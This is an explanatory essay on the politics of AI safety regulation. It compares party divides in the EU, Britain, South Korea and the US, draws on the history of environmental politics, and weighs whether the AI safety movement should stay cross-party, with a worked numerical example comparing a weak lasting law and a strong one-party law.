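The AI delay had much wider support than the EPP and the three groups to its right, which have enough seats to pass a law on their own. Six days before the vote on the delay, the EPP had relied on those three groups to weaken the rules on companies' environmental and human-rights duties. The delay received 569 votes, of which those four groups and Renew could have supplied at most 452. Even if all the independents also voted for it, at least 84 votes must have come from the Socialists, Greens or Left.

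In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. They also agreed on a measure that both left and right could support, a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

The postponement did not cover the main duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, so it affected protections against discrimination in fields such as hiring and lending more than protections against catastrophe. Trump's AI Action Plan had a similar effect in America.

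### Why is the party divide weaker?

Proportional voting and coalitions could explain why parties divide little over AI risk in the EU, but not in Britain. No group in the European Parliament has more than about a quarter of the seats, so anyone who wants a law has to bargain with rivals, and a group that has helped write a law has less reason to campaign against it later. Britain elects one MP per district by simple plurality and usually has a single-party government, yet Labour and the Conservatives have followed much the same policy on frontier models.

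South Korea is another difficult case for this explanation, because it shows that two-party politics and a domestic AI industry do not always make AI a partisan issue. Two rival parties dominate its politics, and it has its own AI developers. Yet in December 2024 its legislature passed a broad AI law almost unanimously, less than two weeks after impeaching the president.

The absence of leading labs could still affect how parties divide. Most of the companies that European rules would restrain are American, so French socialists and German conservatives can both regulate them without threatening many jobs at home. France's government fought the rules when the interests of Mistral, a French company, were at stake, but the resulting split was mainly between countries and institutions rather than between left and right. Britain is a mixed case because Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs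 to an American company.

Money may be part of the reason too. AI-focused super PACs spent more than $72 million on the 2026 American elections. In Britain's 2024 general election, a party could legally spend only about £34 million (roughly $43 million) on its entire national campaign. Outside groups had far lower limits, so an AI company has fewer ways to reward or punish a British party.

Party leaders' signals seem at least as important. Sunak and Burnham both told their supporters that AI could be catastrophic, while Trump dismissed many such warnings. If Badenoch or Reform's leader, Nigel Farage, began attacking AI safety as a left-wing cause, British voters might divide as well. Researchers could test this by interviewing the same voters before and after such a change, ideally in several countries at once.

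Researchers could run another test using the European Parliament's records of votes on individual amendments, comparing how often members sided with their group and with colleagues from their own country. If French members of different groups voted together on general-purpose models but split on facial recognition, that would suggest that domestic developers weaken party divisions on the first issue but not the second. The coalition explanation would gain support if countries became more divided over AI after changing their voting systems or moving from coalition to single-party rule. Few countries make such changes, so that evidence will take longer to collect.

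## Would AI safety gain or lose from belonging to one party?

Because different parties control Congress and the White House, neither can pass a federal AI law alone before January 2029. Until then, the AI safety movement would probably lose more than it gained by siding with one party. After that, the answer depends on how long a law passed by one party alone would last and when the danger arrives. Both sides of the debate cite the history of American environmental politics, in which the parties first competed to clean up the air and later split over climate change.

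### How the environment became a party issue

In 1965, 28% of Americans considered air pollution a somewhat or very serious problem. By 1970, 69% did. President Richard Nixon, a Republican, did not share their concern, but he expected to face Senator Edmund Muskie, a Democrat known as "Mr. Clean", in the 1972 election, so he proposed a stronger air pollution bill than Muskie's. Muskie responded with an even stronger one, which required carmakers to cut pollution from new cars by 90% in six years, according to Salon's *Nixon's environmental bandwagon* (2016).

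In 1970, the Senate passed Muskie's clean air bill 73 to 0, and the House passed its own version 374 to 1. Nixon considered vetoing the final Clean Air Act but signed it. Another Republican president, George H. W. Bush, strengthened the law in 1990 after the Senate voted 89 to 10 and the House 401 to 25, according to the Natural Resources Council of Maine's *Climate Action Needs Bipartisan Spirit*. The 1970 law was strong partly because politicians in both parties wanted credit for it, so an issue can be central to party competition without belonging to either party.

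Climate change also began as a concern of both parties. Ronald Reagan's administration helped create the United Nations panel that reviews climate science, and in 1992 the Senate approved a UN climate treaty without a roll call. But the politician most associated with the issue was Al Gore, a Democrat who had led hearings on it in the House. In 1989 fossil fuel and manufacturing companies formed a coalition to oppose limits on emissions, and conservative think tanks later began publishing work that questioned the science.

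Two defeats followed while Gore was vice president. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax but dropped it because it was so unpopular, and Republicans won the House the next year. In 1997 Gore helped rescue talks on the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that limited emissions from rich countries but not developing ones. The Senate had already voted unanimously against any treaty of that kind, and Clinton never submitted the protocol for ratification.

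Since 1997 the polling company Gallup has asked Americans when the effects of global warming will begin. The table shows how many said the effects had already begun.

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52% | 48% | 4 |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 34 |
| 2016 | 75% | 41% | 34 |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |

The first three rows come from Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh's *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (2016), and the last from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* National opinion moved much less. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who think human activity is the main cause of warming has stayed between 45% and 53% since 2016. In March 2026, 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans thought so.

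### Who caused the split?

In *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that particular people's choices made environmentalism partisan in the United States. He points out that Republicans already favored small government in the 1980s, when the parties agreed about the environment. In a 2021 Pew survey of 17 rich countries, seven had no significant left-right gap on climate, and the American gap was almost twice as wide as any other. France and South Korea have bitter party politics but almost no party divide on the environment, according to AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*. Heninger concludes that environmentalists should have allied with rising Republicans as well as with Al Gore, though he blames fossil fuel companies more than environmentalists.

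*A Review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Heninger shows the split happened but not that other choices would have prevented it. Environmentalists and fossil fuel companies may have had opposite interests, and each side was powerful enough to win over a party. This theory would explain why the fight broke out in the 1990s, when politicians first proposed policies that would seriously cut the companies' profits. The post also doubts that environmentalists could have "magicked up a Republican Al Gore" and suggests that without Gore, both parties might have ignored the problem.

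Heninger's foreign examples don't settle the dispute, because France and South Korea produce almost no oil or gas. The United States has both a large fossil fuel industry and most of the leading AI developers, so the theory of opposite interests would predict a partisan split over AI too. But AI companies disagree about regulation much more than oil companies did in 1993, and Anthropic has paid for campaigns that support regulation.

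There is better evidence about how the split spread to voters. Merkley and Stecula's *Party Cues in the News* (2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an automated analysis of news coverage. It found that Republicans' doubts about climate science were associated with messages from party leaders, especially Democratic ones. An experiment with 3,000 Americans also tested whether such messages cause doubt, and the paper concludes that Democratic leaders provoked a backlash. Tesler's *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (2017) found that conservatives' exposure to the news strongly predicted doubts about climate change but had no influence on doubts about evolution. This suggests that they learned to doubt climate change from politics rather than from a general distrust of science.

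If opinion on AI works the same way, a warning about superintelligence from Bernie Sanders or Barack Obama could make some Republicans less worried, even if the warning is accurate. The same warning from Steve Bannon would not have that effect on them, though it might put off Democrats.

### What the split did to policy

In AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?*, Heninger counted major environmental laws and amendments in each presidential term since 1945 and found that Congress passed most of them from the 1960s to the 1980s. The Senate unanimously ratified four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but between 1989 and 2001 the United States signed four more that the Senate would not ratify. In 1990 more than 70% of each party wanted the government to spend more on the environment. Over the next 20 years, support fell dramatically among Republicans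 and barely changed among Democrats.

Presidents also began to undo each other's work. George W. Bush abandoned the Kyoto Protocol. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement, Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump left again. AI policy has already had one such reversal, when Trump revoked Biden's executive order.

Partisanship may not explain the whole decline in lawmaking. By 1990 Congress had already written the basic environmental laws, so it had less left to do, although Heninger partly allows for this by counting amendments. Bipartisan support for a law doesn't guarantee steady enforcement either. The Clean Air Act "remains the foundation of modern air pollution regulation" (Legal Planet, *The Clean Air Act Turn Fifty*, 2020), but Trump's second administration has used its discretion to weaken limits on power plant emissions.

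### Nuclear power, modified food, ozone and Covid-19

Other scientific and technological risks have taken different courses in American politics.

| Issue | Did the parties sort? | What set it off, or prevented it | What became of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Partly; Republicans are keener, but many Democrats also approve | Environmental groups on the left turned against it in the 1970s; an accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 alarmed the public | Utilities ordered almost no new reactors for decades, partly because of cost; in 2024 the Senate voted 88 to 2 to speed up licensing |
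| Genetically modified food | Hardly | No national party leader made it a cause | In 2016 both parties supplied votes for a federal labeling law that overrode Vermont's stricter one |
| Ozone layer | No | Scientists found a hole over Antarctica, and chemical companies could make substitutes for the gases responsible | Reagan backed the 1987 Montreal Protocol, and the Senate ratified it unanimously |
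| Covid-19 | Yes, within months | Trump played down the virus in an election year, and governors closed schools and businesses | The Senate passed a relief bill 96 to 0 in March 2020; a year later, another passed without a Republican vote |

The burden a remedy puts on people may explain part of the difference. Replacing the gases that damage the ozone layer changed little in most people's lives, while closing schools and businesses changed a great deal. A rule that makes a few AI companies test their models is more like the ozone treaty in this respect, and a long pause in AI development is more like a lockdown. This fits the finding from state legislatures that the choice of policy tool is one of four things that can turn an AI bill partisan. But the burden cannot be the whole explanation, since the parties also divided over Covid vaccines, which were free.

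Five cases, including climate change, are too few to support a general rule, and they are not a random sample. Writers who worry about partisanship tend to choose climate change because it went badly, while hopeful writers choose ozone because it went well. Risks that both parties ignored are easily forgotten, though they would show the harm neutrality can do. A fairer test would be to list every new technological risk that Congress considered over several decades, then record which ones divided the parties and which led to lasting laws.

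### The case for staying cross-party

The simplest argument against tying AI safety to one party is that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and a party rarely has that many seats. Even a party that can pass a law alone will eventually lose an election, and its opponents will have no stake in keeping the law.

A second argument against AI safety belonging to one party is that people would stop judging the facts on their merits. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) listed politicization among the ways people could lose the ability to jointly assess the risk of extinction from AI, and used climate change as their example. They recommended watching whether AI researchers feel free to give their honest views, and whether the public and the experts agree about the risk. An engineer who finds a dangerous flaw in a model might hesitate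 to report it if colleagues would take the report as a sign of how she votes.

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes a way to avoid this. It gives the example of an astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth and keeps posting about zoning reform between television appearances. Her views on zoning may be right, but they make the asteroid look like one more political cause. The essay acknowledges that AI safety is political, since it involves asking governments to regulate very rich companies. But it argues that the movement's organizations should take no position on anything else, its public figures should keep their other opinions to themselves, and everyone should seek advocates in both parties.

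Organizations would find those rules easier to follow than donors would. Dustin Moskovitz, the movement's largest funder, can fund strictly neutral research and still give millions to Democrats, and Republicans will notice those donations. The essay also blames climate activists for taking positions on every other cause, but Heninger's critic points out that the report itself expresses uncertainty about how far environmental groups had taken up social justice when the split began.

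Others in the movement suggest briefing journalists of different political leanings at the same time, setting up a confidential database where AI companies can report incidents, and neither joining nor attacking researchers who study discrimination. In Heninger's history, the energy tax and Kyoto both failed, giving Republicans something to campaign against and achieving nothing for the climate. The Sanders-Casar ban on superintelligence could have the same effect if it fails, although Republicans have so far attacked it less than critics of the Democrats attacked the energy tax.

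### The case for a party home

Support from both parties can leave an issue a low priority for both. More than three years after Hawley and Blumenthal jointly proposed AI licensing, Congress had not passed a law on catastrophic AI risk. Less than three months before the 2026 elections, the Democratic Party still had no stated vision for AI, according to Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026). A party that owned the issue would have a reason to give it time, money and a place in its campaigns.

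Climate change shows what a party can achieve on an issue it owns. In 2010 a bill to limit emissions died in the Senate, where some Democrats opposed it. By 2022 Democrats were united enough to pass the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, through a 50-50 Senate with no Republican votes. But three years later, Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill" ended many of the act's clean-energy tax credits early.

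Some one-party laws last. In 2010, Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, without a Republican vote, and it survived a Republican attempt to repeal it in 2017. By then millions of people had insurance they did not want to lose. An AI safety law would have few such defenders, because people can't tell when it has saved them from a disaster. It might last longer if it also gave voters something they would miss, such as a right to sue.

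Several writers want the AI safety movement to find more supporters before it worries about neutrality. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field may need a broader base to get what it wants. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI Safety Needs a Different Kind of Movement*, suggests going to town halls, unions and churches, and working with No Kings, a protest movement against Trump. Working with No Kings would mean taking a partisan side, though churches could help the movement reach voters in both parties.

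One reader commented on the essay about second causes that the AI safety movement should openly join the left. He argued that people who kept away from the left had gone to work for AI companies and helped them race. The author replied that much of the left considers AI a scam and so rejects the movement's main premise. That reply is less persuasive now that Sanders and other progressives are trying to ban superintelligence because they think the technology could work. The author also replied that Republicans will hold the White House until at least the 2028 election, and that point still applies.

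In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht objects to mass campaigns of any political leaning. He argues that the best policies change as the technology does, and that a crowd that has rallied behind one demand cannot easily switch to another. His example is a movement built around a training threshold of 10^25 operations, which he thought was already unworkable in September 2025. The Sanders-Casar bill used the same number a year later. Leicht also fears that people with larger followings would take over the movement for their own causes, such as opposition to big companies in general.

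Another argument for choosing a party is that AI may become partisan by 2028 whatever the movement does, because politicians in a two-party system look for ways to turn any prominent issue against their opponents. In that case, the movement would do better to negotiate terms with a party early than to be assigned to one later. NOTUS reported in June 2026 that views on AI in Congress already "largely track party lines", and there were hints in the September polls that voters were following. But prominent issues don't always divide the parties. Air pollution was one in 1970, and both parties competed over it. Each party had many liberals and conservatives then, so avoiding a split might be harder today.

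### Passing quiet bills first

Leicht proposes a way to delay the problem. In *Seductive Salience*, an April 2026 essay, he argues that once voters care strongly about AI, AI policy will depend on how they feel about other things. If unemployment rises, they will blame AI whether or not it is the cause. Politicians will then fit AI into their existing fights, and the details of bills will suffer.

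He therefore sorts policies by how much precision they need. International treaties and rules for frontier models need a lot, and a clumsy version could do harm, for example by leading companies to keep their most powerful models in-house, where outsiders can't examine them. He wants experts, legislators and companies to settle these policies before most voters are paying attention. Other policies, such as large payments to people who lose their jobs, can pass only if the public demands them. Public anger is also effective at blocking bills, as it was with the moratorium, because opponents don't have to agree on a replacement.

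Leicht thinks companies have a reason to cooperate, because a compromise now would protect them from harsher rules later. He suggests that the industry's and the safety movement's political groups could both use their money to discourage candidates from picking a fight over frontier rules. This would keep voters out of the decision for a while, an objection that Leicht admits keeps him up at night. He answers that elected representatives may work out a solution first and let voters judge it at the next election. That is a reasonable way to write a testing standard, but a less convincing way to decide whether anyone should build superintelligence, because voters could not reverse that decision afterwards.

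Congress has passed at least one AI law with support from both parties. The Take It Down Act of 2025 bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar sponsored it, and the House approved it 409 to 2. Melania Trump's campaign for the bill drew attention to it, but it dealt with a harm that almost nobody defends and put little burden on AI developers.

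It may already be too late to pass bills on frontier models quietly. ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, a 2026 interview with Leicht, remarked in its introduction that public attention to AI felt very different from six months earlier. Since then, AI companies' leaders have called for a slowdown and candidates have fought elections partly over data centers. Smaller measures, such as more money for the government's model testers, might still pass without much notice.

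### A weak law that lasts or a strong one that doesn't

The disagreement is partly about numbers, and an invented example makes the main ones visible. Assume that without any new law there is a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe between 2027 and 2038. Congress has two options:

- **A weak law with support from both parties.** It takes effect at the start of 2027, survives every change of power, and prevents 20% of the danger each year.
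- **A strong law from one party.** It takes effect in 2029, after that party wins the White House and Congress, and prevents 60% of the danger each year. The other party repeals it at the start of 2033.

If the danger is spread evenly across the years, each year carries a 1% chance. The weak law then prevents 12 × 1% × 20% = 2.4 percentage points of risk, and the strong law prevents the same amount (4 × 1% × 60%). The table shows what happens if the danger is concentrated in certain years.

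| When the danger comes | Weak law prevents | Strong law prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly, 1% a year | 2.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Mostly 2027–2028 (4% a year, then 0.4%) | 2.4 points | 1.0 point |
| Mostly 2029–2032 (2.5% a year, 0.25% in other years) | 2.4 points | 6.0 points |
| Mostly 2033–2038 (1.5% a year, 0.5% before that) | 2.4 points | 1.2 points |

The strong law does much better if the danger comes while its party is in power, and worse if it comes before or after. The result also depends on assuming that the strong law is repealed. If it lasted through 2038, it would prevent 6 points even with the danger spread evenly. If the weak law were only for show and prevented 5% of the danger, it would prevent 0.6 points, less than the strong law does in any row.

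Congress could also pass the weak law now and the strong one in 2029. If the danger is spread evenly, that would reduce it by 4 points, provided that repealing the strong law left the weak one in place. But Republicans have less reason to help in 2027 if they expect the movement to campaign against them in 2028. They might also insist that a weak federal law preempt state laws, which would remove the protection of stricter ones.

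People who favor the cross-party route therefore have to show that a useful law can pass soon. In the even case, each year of delay lowers the weak law's value by 0.2 points, and a delay until 2031 would lower it by a third. People who want AI safety to belong to one party have to show either that the worst danger will come while that party governs or that its opponents would find the law hard to repeal. If they expect the danger before 2029, they also have to explain how their party would get a law past a president or a Congress from the other party.
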